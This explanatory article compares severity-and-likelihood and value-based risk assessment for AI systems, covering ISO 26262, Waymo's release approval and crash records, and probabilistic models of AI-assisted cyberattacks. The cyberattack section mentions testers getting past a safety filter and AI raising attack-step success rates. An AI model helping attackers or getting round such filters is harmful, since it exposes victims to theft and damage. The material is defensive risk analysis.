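# Approaches to risk assessment of AI systems: severity-and-likelihood methods and value-based methods

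## What risk assessment is, and the two ways of organising it

Risk assessment is the systematic study of what harm a product, activity or technology could do, and whether that possibility is acceptable. Engineers assess reactors and bridges, and public health officials assess chemicals. Companies, regulators and researchers now also assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots, self-driving cars, and programs that rank job applicants or select benefit claims for investigation. The organisation that develops or supplies a system (its provider) or the one that uses it (its deployer) may have to carry out the assessment. The people the system could harm are often outside both organisations.

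There are two broad ways to organise a risk assessment. In a severity-and-likelihood method, the assessor lists the harmful events that could happen and rates each by how bad it would be and how probable it is. In a value-based method, the assessor starts with the values people want to protect, such as fairness, privacy or autonomy, and asks how the system might violate each. Two careful teams using different methods can raise different concerns about the same system.

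### The steps that all assessments share

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known to engineers as Guide 51, sets out the usual order of work. Two international standards bodies published it for people who draft safety standards. The assessor first sets the scope by identifying who will use the product, who else it will affect, what it is for and how people are likely to misuse it. The assessor then lists the hazards, which are conditions or system behaviours that could lead to harm, over the product's whole life, from installation to disposal. The next step is to estimate the risk from each hazard and judge whether it is tolerable. If it is not, the designers reduce it and the assessor repeats the assessment. The risk that remains after the safeguards is called the residual risk.

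Value-based assessments follow much the same steps, but with a different kind of list and often a different test of what is acceptable. The engineering version also involves values, but they enter at the end of the analysis, as a threshold. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a language model whose biased answers harm or favour some groups disproportionately. The biased answers are the hazard, and Khlaaf expresses the risk by rating both their severity and their likelihood. The severity is "critical", since the results could include incitement or discrimination that injures several people, and the likelihood is "occasional", meaning a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

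### Risk as probability and severity

ISO/IEC defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the ...". The probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. If a chatbot sometimes misstates the dose of a medicine, for example, the probability of harm depends on how many people ask it about medicines, how often it gets the dose wrong, and whether a pharmacist catches the mistake.

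That guide defines harm as damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Assessments of AI need a broader definition that covers setbacks to a person, a group or society, including financial loss and unfair treatment. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, keeps the engineers' formula and extends it to fundamental rights.

ISO also has a different definition, in its standard on risk management for organisations, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider this definition less relevant to advanced AI, whose risks extend beyond the developer to society at large. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) similarly distinguishes an organisation's objectives from people's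 health, safety and rights. If a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan, an assessment based on the organisational definition can count the risk of a lawsuit but leave out the harm to the applicant.

The most influential account of how to analyse risk comes from two American risk analysts, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduce the analysis to three questions:

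1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. The scenario, its probability *p* and its damage *x* form a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), and the risk is the complete set of triplets. Critics of a large American study of reactor accidents had objected that such a list can never be complete, and that the scenarios nobody has thought of are the ones to fear. Kaplan and Garrick concede this and add a line to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. This includes unidentified scenarios in the estimate, but doesn't show designers what to fix.

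They also distinguish frequency from probability, which are often confused. A frequency is the measurable result of repeated trials, while a probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief, which one can hold even about an event that has never happened. To give the number a shared meaning, they use a lottery basket with a thousand numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. The distinction matters for new technology. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that an assessor who accepts only observed frequencies may assign a probability of zero to a harm that nobody has yet recorded. A provider would then have a reason to collect as little data as possible.

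### Expected harm and the risk matrix

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Expected harm is the sum of these products over all the possible events:

Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E, and s(E) is the severity of the harm it would cause. A 1 in 10 chance of a harm of size 10 gives a risk of 0.1 × 10 = 1. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of size 1,000 gives 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so by this measure the frequent minor harm and the rare severe harm are equally risky.

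Kaplan and Garrick rejected the definition of risk as probability times consequence. They wrote that risk is probability *and* consequence, which a single number cannot convey. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, is more precise about when this product can guide a decision. In one example, a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. There are so many accidents that random variation averages out, and the compulsory rule will in fact save about a hundred lives a year. In another, the choice is between a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills 50 people and a 0.1 probability of one that kills a single person. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but if the choice comes only once, nothing averages out, and Hansson finds no compelling reason to go by the lower figure. An AI system can present both situations at once,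 since it can make millions of small errors a day and also create the risk of a catastrophe that would happen once or never.

The scale at which an AI system is used also makes the unit of counting important. Gasiola and colleagues note that the chance of harm in one interaction may be tiny while the chance of some harm during the year is large. A chatbot that harms one user in every million conversations, and holds ten million conversations a year, will harm about ten people a year. Both figures are correct, but a provider who wants a low rating will prefer the rate per conversation.

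Often the assessor has no trustworthy numbers at all and works with rough levels. A risk matrix is a table that turns a severity level and a likelihood level into a risk level. Touzet and colleagues cite the British government's National Risk Register, which uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. A small matrix might look like this:

| Likelihood | Minor harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
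|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium |

If a 1 in 10 chance counts as likely and a harm of size 10 as minor, the frequent nuisance falls in the top left corner of the table and the rare disaster in the bottom right. Both are rated medium, which agrees with the calculation. But whoever drew up the table could have written "high" in the bottom right corner, and the disaster would then have taken priority. A matrix therefore contains a decision about how much to fear rare catastrophes, which its users may never notice. Its levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them, so arithmetic on them can mislead.

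### Starting from values

A value is something people consider worth protecting or promoting. An assessment that starts from values begins with a list of what to protect. In *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, urged the European Commission to begin with human rights instead of focusing on operational risks, as the Commission had planned.

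The change of starting point also changes who has to take part in the assessment. An engineer can tell where a brake might fail, but the staff who eat in a canteen know better than an engineer whether a camera there humiliates them. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, hold that the seriousness of an intrusion depends partly on how the individual, the group and society perceive it. An assessor who accepts this needs the people affected both to draw up the list and to say what would count as a violation.

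Considering values also means considering who bears the harm, which expected harm leaves out. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 0.9 probability of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 probability of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 compared with 10. Hansson argues that a rational person might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

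Some value-based methods rule out certain violations whatever their probability. Applied strictly, this rule has absurd results. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how probable a rights-violating harm must be for the risk itself to violate rights, and Hansson replies that a ban on every such risk would forbid driving a car through a town where other people live. Setting a minimum probability does not solve this problem, because a theory that counts stealing a penny as a rights violation has no principled way to choose the minimum. Absolute limits make more sense when the violation is part of how the system works. A program that identifies every face in a public square intrudes on the privacy of passers-by each time it runs, so estimating the probability of that intrusion adds little.

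Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objects that AI developers treat a system as safe once it behaves according to human values. In engineering terms, those values are requirements. A system can meet well-meant requirements and still hurt people, so someone must still look for the hazards.

### Moral values and legal rights

Lists of values draw on moral values, which bind people by conviction or promise, and on fundamental rights, which are values that the law protects for every person. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for instance, protects personal data, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, describe how European policy moved from moral values to fundamental rights. In 2019 a group of 52 experts published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency, privacy, fairness and environmental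 well-being. Within months the same group recommended new legal safeguards.

When an assessment is based on legal rights, courts can attach consequences to a violation. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which the EU's court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. An assessment based on moral values can cover more. A company may care about honesty or human contact, which no charter explicitly guarantees, and an assessment limited to legal rights could miss both.

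Lawyers also disagree about whether rights can be measured. In the yes-or-no view, a right is either respected or violated. COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach* reports that the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt defended this view at a conference in Utrecht. She argued that because the EU's Court of Justice finds violations without proof of harm, an impact assessment (a documented study of a system's effects on people) should not require it either. In the graded view, the assessor forecasts harmful events and measures their likelihood and severity, much as an engineer would.

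Malgieri and Santos see weaknesses in both approaches. Grading risks draws attention to losses that already have a measure, chiefly money and health, so assessors may overlook an invasion of privacy that causes no such loss. The yes-or-no approach does include such invasions, but it gives assessors no way to rank problems, while several EU laws call for an assessment of likelihood and severity. It is also often unclear whether a new use of technology violates a right until a court has ruled.

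Their solution is to grade the interference, meaning any limitation of a right, whether or not it is justified. Only an unjustified interference is a violation. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with the stranger's private life. Filming the stranger interferes more, filming someone through a living-room window more still, and filming someone in the toilet about as much as anything could. A judge must still decide whether a right was violated, but interferences can be ranked, and the European courts themselves refer to the "seriousness" of an interference. Grading is plausible for ranking but less so for multiplication, since nobody has shown that filming someone through a living-room window is three times worse than filming them in a crowd. When the EU's data protection law was still a proposal, Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit had already warned in *A risk to a right?*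 that merging risks with rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways.

### Four questions for any method

Severity-and-likelihood methods developed in safety engineering, in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Value-based methods come from the ethics of technology and human rights law. European regulation brought the two together. It had used risk to control environmental and health hazards before lawmakers extended the idea to personal data and then to AI.

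Four questions make it possible to compare methods with such different origins, and they apply to each of the eight cases that follow.

- **What does the method start from?** It may be a list of hazards, a list of values or a list of rights. Whatever is missing from the list will probably be missing from the result.
- **What information does it need?** Accident records, expert estimates, interviews with the people affected and court judgments differ greatly in cost, and for a new system some of them do not exist yet.
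- **What does it produce?** A probability, a coloured cell in a matrix and a written argument about discrimination each support a different kind of decision.
- **When does it say stop?** An assessor may call a halt because the residual risk exceeds a threshold or because the system would violate a right that nobody may trade away. Some methods contain no such rule, and the decision then falls to whoever reads the report.

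## Automated cars: hazard ratings checked against crash records

Carmakers rated hazards by severity and likelihood long before automated cars existed. Cars are a good test of the method because police forces and regulators count crashes, so outsiders can compare a company's assessment with what later happened on the road. This is rarely possible for other AI systems.

### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

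ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list the ways a system could malfunction, such as by turning the steering wheel on its own, and pair each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone. They then give each pair three ratings.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that the victim will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It runs from E0 (situations so improbable that engineers can ignore them) through levels such as E2 (less than 1 percent of driving time) to E4 (more than 10 percent). Controllability is the chance that the driver or someone else can still prevent the harm. It runs from C0, where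 almost anyone could prevent it, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten drivers could.

None of the three ratings covers how often the part itself fails. The designers do not know that yet, and the purpose of the ratings is to decide how rare the failure has to be. The result is a required integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. For a D hazard, the usual target is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation, along with the most thorough design and testing. For hazards of the highest severity, S3, the levels are:

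| Exposure | C1 (easy to control) | C2 | C3 (hard to control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very rare) | none | none | A |
| E2 | none | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 (common) | B | C | D |

Suppose a fault could turn the steering wheel sharply at speed. The crash could kill (S3), the car spends much of its time at that speed (E4), and most drivers could not correct the swerve in time (C3). The steering system therefore needs level D. If the fault could occur only while the car was towing a trailer, which takes up less than one percent of driving time, exposure would drop to E2 and the required level to B, even though the crash would be just as deadly.

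The level depends on the sum of the three ratings, provided none is zero. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Adding ordinal ratings is usually a mistake, but it is defensible for exposure and controllability because their levels are roughly a factor of ten apart, so adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities. Severity has no comparable unit, yet the table treats the step from a probably fatal injury to a severe but survivable one as equal to a tenfold drop in exposure. This is a value judgement of a kind found in any risk matrix.

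### Crashes in which nothing has broken

Two of the standard's assumptions no longer hold when the car has no driver. One is that somebody at the wheel might regain control. With nobody there to do so, most hazard ratings move towards C3.

A driverless car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed. Driverless cars rely on machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote. For example, the camera can deliver a sharp picture and the computer can run without error, but the software may not recognise a man carrying a sheet of plywood as a pedestrian.

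A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards such as the limits of sensors and software, gaps in the specification, and foreseeable misuse. Engineers work to make known dangerous scenarios safe, and use simulation and road tests to look for unknown ones, a search they can never finish. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that a car that behaves exactly as specified still carries some risk because it acts in open traffic.

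Cars that run identical software also create a risk that human drivers don't. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a faulty update, or a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights, could cause many severe crashes at once. Forecasts that treat crashes as independent events would not account for this. Philip Koopman is an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, and William Widen is a law professor.

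Since no single rating covers all these hazards, developers write a safety case. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Koopman and Widen explain that carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles and are not legally required to follow the industry's safety standards. No regulator there has to accept the safety case before the car goes on the road, so the company decides whether to go ahead or stop.

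### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how the company decides whether a new release (a particular combination of software and vehicle) is ready. The test is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the car industry's standards and American regulators define safety.

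The decision draws on twelve criteria, several of which are traditional severity-and-likelihood assessments. For each possible cause of a hazard, engineers estimate its probability and the worst harm that could plausibly follow, and they look for a remedy if the risk exceeds a target. Gaps between the car's intended and actual behavior go into a risk matrix. Any risk that stays above "very low" after safeguards becomes an "escalated issue", which staff must review and resolve by a deadline.

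Other criteria compare the car with human drivers. Waymo tests its software against a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver, in simulated conflicts that another road user starts. It also predicts the release's collision rate per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with human crash rates. Further criteria cover cyberattacks, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, rare situations that could cause grave injuries, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Once the cars are on the road, staff monitor them and can suspend all or part of the service.

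The specialists responsible for each criterion report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as limiting the miles the fleet drives, starting in only some cities, or excluding dense fog. Limiting the mileage is the least targeted condition, but it reliably reduces the expected harm.

Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to add up all the sources of risk in a single figure, so the board has to judge the twelve results as a whole, without a formula. A poor result on one criterion doesn't automatically stop a release, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. Their paper gives no numerical targets, since they want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. An outsider can therefore learn from it what Waymo examines, but not how much risk the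 company would consider unreasonable. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a car is ready. The staff who independently check the process also work for Waymo.

### The crash record

Road results are much easier to examine. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, using data from 271.3 million driverless miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

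| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| An airbag firing in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

The top row is based on very few crashes: Waymo had about 3 with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. The same calculation for injuries of any kind gives roughly 79% to 85%, so the improvement is large even at the low end of either range.

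The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, 9 with cyclists, compared with 65, and 8 with motorcyclists, compared with 43. For rear-end collisions, the reduction was only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. The difference was not statistically significant for head-on collisions and secondary crashes, two of the smaller categories of airbag crashes.

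The comparison depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers built from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where the cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Location matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. They also counted vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Counting it once would have made human driving look safer than it is, because a collision between a Waymo and another car counts once against Waymo's mileage alone.

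The researchers made one correction that favours Waymo. They raised the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of these crashes are not reported to police, according to a federal estimate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The correction is reasonable, but the estimate is national, and underreporting may differ from city to city. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected for underreporting.

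A more serious doubt is whether the computer driver accounts for the better safety record, since the average human drives an older car and some human drivers are drunk. Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for when modern safety equipment hides a computer driver's poor performance. An insurance study cited on Waymo's page found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

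The result has also remained consistent over more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons that Waymo's own researchers carried out and published in a peer-reviewed journal. The earlier one covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The later one covered 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction was again at intersections.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an outside check by comparing federal reports of crashes involving automated cars with police records of human crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.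 The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which crashes it covers.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, note that the public federal crash reports don't include mileage. Outsiders still depend on the companies for that figure, which they need to calculate crash rates.

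### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its top category but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. Koopman and Widen put the American average at one death per 74 million miles, which would mean between three and four deaths over 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average would have about a 1 in 40 chance of causing no deaths over that distance, and about a 1 in 8 chance of causing at most one. Zero deaths would therefore be only just enough evidence that the fleet is safer than average, and one death would make the result inconclusive. The average also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for taxis on city streets.

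With so few cases, each one matters, and some are hard to classify. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, for its own cars and for human drivers. Koopman and Widen also want all crashes counted, because good drivers often avoid collisions that would have been someone else's fault.

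Some indirect evidence comes from Waymo, which reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash that the original driver had started and 82% of those in which the driver had been responding to someone else. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and it covers only crashes that humans had, so it cannot include fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

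More miles will help only up to a point, because the totals combine many versions of the software. Koopman warns in a more recent essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, that any update or expansion to new areas can weaken predictions from past data. A good record shows that Waymo's releases have been safe on average so far, but the safety of the next release depends on the approval process.

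### Is a better average enough?

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should be at least as safe as human drivers overall, but they have two main reasons for thinking this is not enough.

Total road deaths can fall while some people face more danger than before. Koopman imagines that all cars become autonomous and American road deaths drop from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He uses this case, which he doesn't expect to happen, to show that almost nobody judges safety by the total alone. Hansson's case of the repairman in the gas leak relies on the same intuition about fairness.

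Sensible engineering could cause less dramatic shifts in who has crashes. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes an automated car travelling between a large truck and a small car. The automated car keeps further from the truck to minimise total harm, because a collision with the small car would be less severe overall. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, even though nobody had chosen that outcome.

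The other reason is negligence. If a driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, a court does not consider how many accidents that driver has avoided. Koopman and Widen write that saving a thousand lives does not entitle someone to commit a homicide. They would hold the computer driver to the same standard as a person and make the manufacturer responsible.

The reply is that people also die when safer cars are delayed. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Smart Cities Dive quotes a public statement in which Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, similarly argued that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by overreactions to "a single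 viral video".

On the evidence so far, the feared shift of risk to pedestrians has not happened. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%, about as much as injury crashes in general. Koopman and Widen also worried that cautious robotaxis might brake unexpectedly and be hit from behind more often. According to Smart Cities Dive, the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by humans. But Waymo's comparison separates pedestrians only from cyclists, not children from adults or wheelchair users from people on foot, so a rise in crashes involving a small group might not show in the total.

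School buses are the best evidence for the other side. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past such buses. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all of them, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that Waymo says it has had no school bus tickets since March.

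The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Crash statistics therefore omit the incidents in which its cars passed stopped school buses, however good the benchmark. A hazard rating can cover them, since an engineer can give "passes a stopped school bus" the highest severity before any child has been hurt. Waymo's twelve criteria include compliance with traffic rules, but the fault still reached the road. The 25 violations don't show whether Waymo is worse than human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. That comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met.

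The reply that the cars save lives is a strong argument against taking the whole fleet off the road over this fault. At the rates in Waymo's table, human drivers covering the same distance would have about one more serious crash every five million miles, and Waymo covers millions of miles a week. The reply is a much weaker argument against narrower measures, such as keeping the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day. That restriction would give up very little of the safety benefit, and Waymo's approval process already allows limits on where a release may drive.

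The argument from negligence is a good reason to make Waymo pay damages when one of its cars runs a red light and hurts someone, however safe the fleet is on average. It is less clearly a reason to ban a fleet that makes such injuries rarer. Similarly, a hospital that loses a malpractice case pays damages but normally stays open.

Koopman proposes replacing the single average with several minimum requirements, all of which a car must meet. It should be no worse than human drivers overall, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. Once a car meets these requirements, he sees no reason to wait for perfection. The requirement about groups is hard to apply because, if road users are divided finely enough, some group will do worse by chance alone. Somebody therefore has to decide which groups count and how large an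 increase in risk is substantial. Koopman also concedes that meeting all the requirements may save somewhat fewer lives at first, and crash data cannot determine how many fewer would be acceptable.

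## AI-assisted cyberattacks: estimating probability and loss

Nobody keeps records of AI-assisted cyberattacks comparable to the crash statistics for cars. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, criminals don't report failed attacks, and the worst attacks that security experts fear have not happened. Analysts therefore have to build their estimates of probability and loss from smaller estimates.

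Engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents using probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into a chain of more ordinary events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick were answering. The paper grew out of a workshop where 22 experts discussed whether such models can work for AI.

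### Searching for hazards by aspects of the system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned the method into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems, with a spreadsheet that guides the assessor. For a power grid, an engineer can list the generators and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the figures. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, so the assessor goes through four groups of "aspects" instead:

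- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning or reasoning.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows, for example about biochemistry or computer security.
- **Affordances** are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet.
- **Impact domains** are where the harm ends up, such as people's health, their livelihoods or public infrastructure.

The assessor takes one aspect at a time, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached the highest level plausible for the system. More thorough versions also assess combinations of aspects, since a system may be dangerous only when it has both the knowledge and the access.

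For each aspect, the assessor considers the hazards that the system may fail at something people want or succeed at something they don't want. Ordinary accuracy tests mostly catch the first kind. An AI-assisted cyberattack is the second kind, because the system competently does what its user asks.

Such hazards are one reason Khlaaf warns against confusing value alignment (making AI systems act on human values and goals) with safety. For example, an automated car may have a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn, and a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car can meet the first requirement while breaking the second. Similarly, a model that helps with a programming task may be doing what its developer intended even if the user is a thief.

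Somebody still has to find out how often the model refuses to help thieves, and how much damage follows when it doesn't, even if developers say that refusing is one of the values they train for.

### From the system to social harm

After finding a hazard, the assessor writes out the path from the system to the people it harms. Wisakanto and colleagues divide this path into six parts: the aspect of the system where it starts, the hazard, the intermediate steps, the mechanisms that spread or enlarge the harm, the point where society is vulnerable, and the area of life that suffers. In one of their examples, a medical AI system makes biased diagnoses. The small harms add up over many patients, other hospitals adopt similar systems with the same bias, and medical practice adapts until doctors depend on them. An entire group of patients ends up with worse health. Assessors trace such paths both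 forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, because each direction can reveal steps that the other misses.

Each step gets a probability that assumes the previous steps have happened. In an invented example, the probability is 0.9 that a system has a dangerous capability, 0.1 that someone then misuses it, and 0.01 that the misuse causes serious harm. The probability of the whole path is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0009, or slightly less than 1 in 1,000.

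Nobody knows such figures exactly, so the final estimate is only a band. Most of the likelihood bands are a factor of ten wide, and the path above would fall in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. There are six bands for severity:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
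| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

In the first three levels, one death counts the same as $10 million of damage. At that rate, the fourth level would begin at $400 billion, but it doesn't, perhaps because of an error. Either way, an assessor who uses the table accepts its dollar value for a life.

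A risk matrix then turns the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. A globally catastrophic event with odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million gets a 6, while a tragic event with odds of 1 in 10 or higher gets a 5. The expected deaths cover almost the same range in both cases, from a handful to several hundred, so the matrix gives some extra weight to rare catastrophes.

Throughout, the assessor logs the evidence, assumptions and reasons behind each estimate, and notes how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, for instance, the assessor would record that figure as partial evidence for one step and explain how closely the test resembled real use. Team members make their estimates separately and then compare their reasons. If they still disagree, the team uses the highest estimate that has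 a good justification. This guards against complacency but gives the most worried member a lot of influence.

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that another team might not get exactly the same results. They chose breadth over precision and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their procedure has no rule for when to stop a release, so whoever reads the report has to set that limit.

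### Four factors in every attack

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has applied the same tradition to a narrower subject and with more mathematics. AI developers usually test a model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if it crosses a threshold. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* because the test doesn't measure how much risk there was or how much of it the safeguards removed. Touzet and colleagues, also mostly from SaferAI, similarly call a capability score an input to a risk model, not its output.

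Murray and colleagues built models of nine scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. The scenarios are:

- email fraud by amateurs
- data theft
- the sale of stolen passwords
- attacks that put a website out of service
- ransomware (locking or stealing a victim's data and demanding payment) against small firms, and the same against large firms
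- sabotage of small infrastructure sites, and of large ones
- espionage by a state

In each scenario the expected loss is the product of four factors:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The model assumes that every step of an attack must succeed, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 objectives. Small improvements to the steps multiply here too. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack works 59% of the time.

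*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* (2025), a post that introduces the models, explains why the experts estimate each factor separately instead of judging the total. It cites a textbook on probability estimates, which cites older studies where estimating the parts separately gave better results. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from and which safeguard would therefore reduce it most.

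Murray and colleagues measure all damage in dollars for simplicity, though they acknowledge that cyberattacks also cause psychological and physical harm and can kill people. When someone steals patients' records from a clinic, the model includes the clinic's costs but doesn't separately measure the harm to patients when strangers learn their diagnoses. It also treats a million-dollar loss as the same harm whether one bank or a thousand pensioners lose the money.

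### From benchmark scores to estimates

The modellers first estimate the loss if AI gave attackers no real help. They use historical figures from police forces, security companies and government agencies, and one expert reviews each model. Then they ask how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

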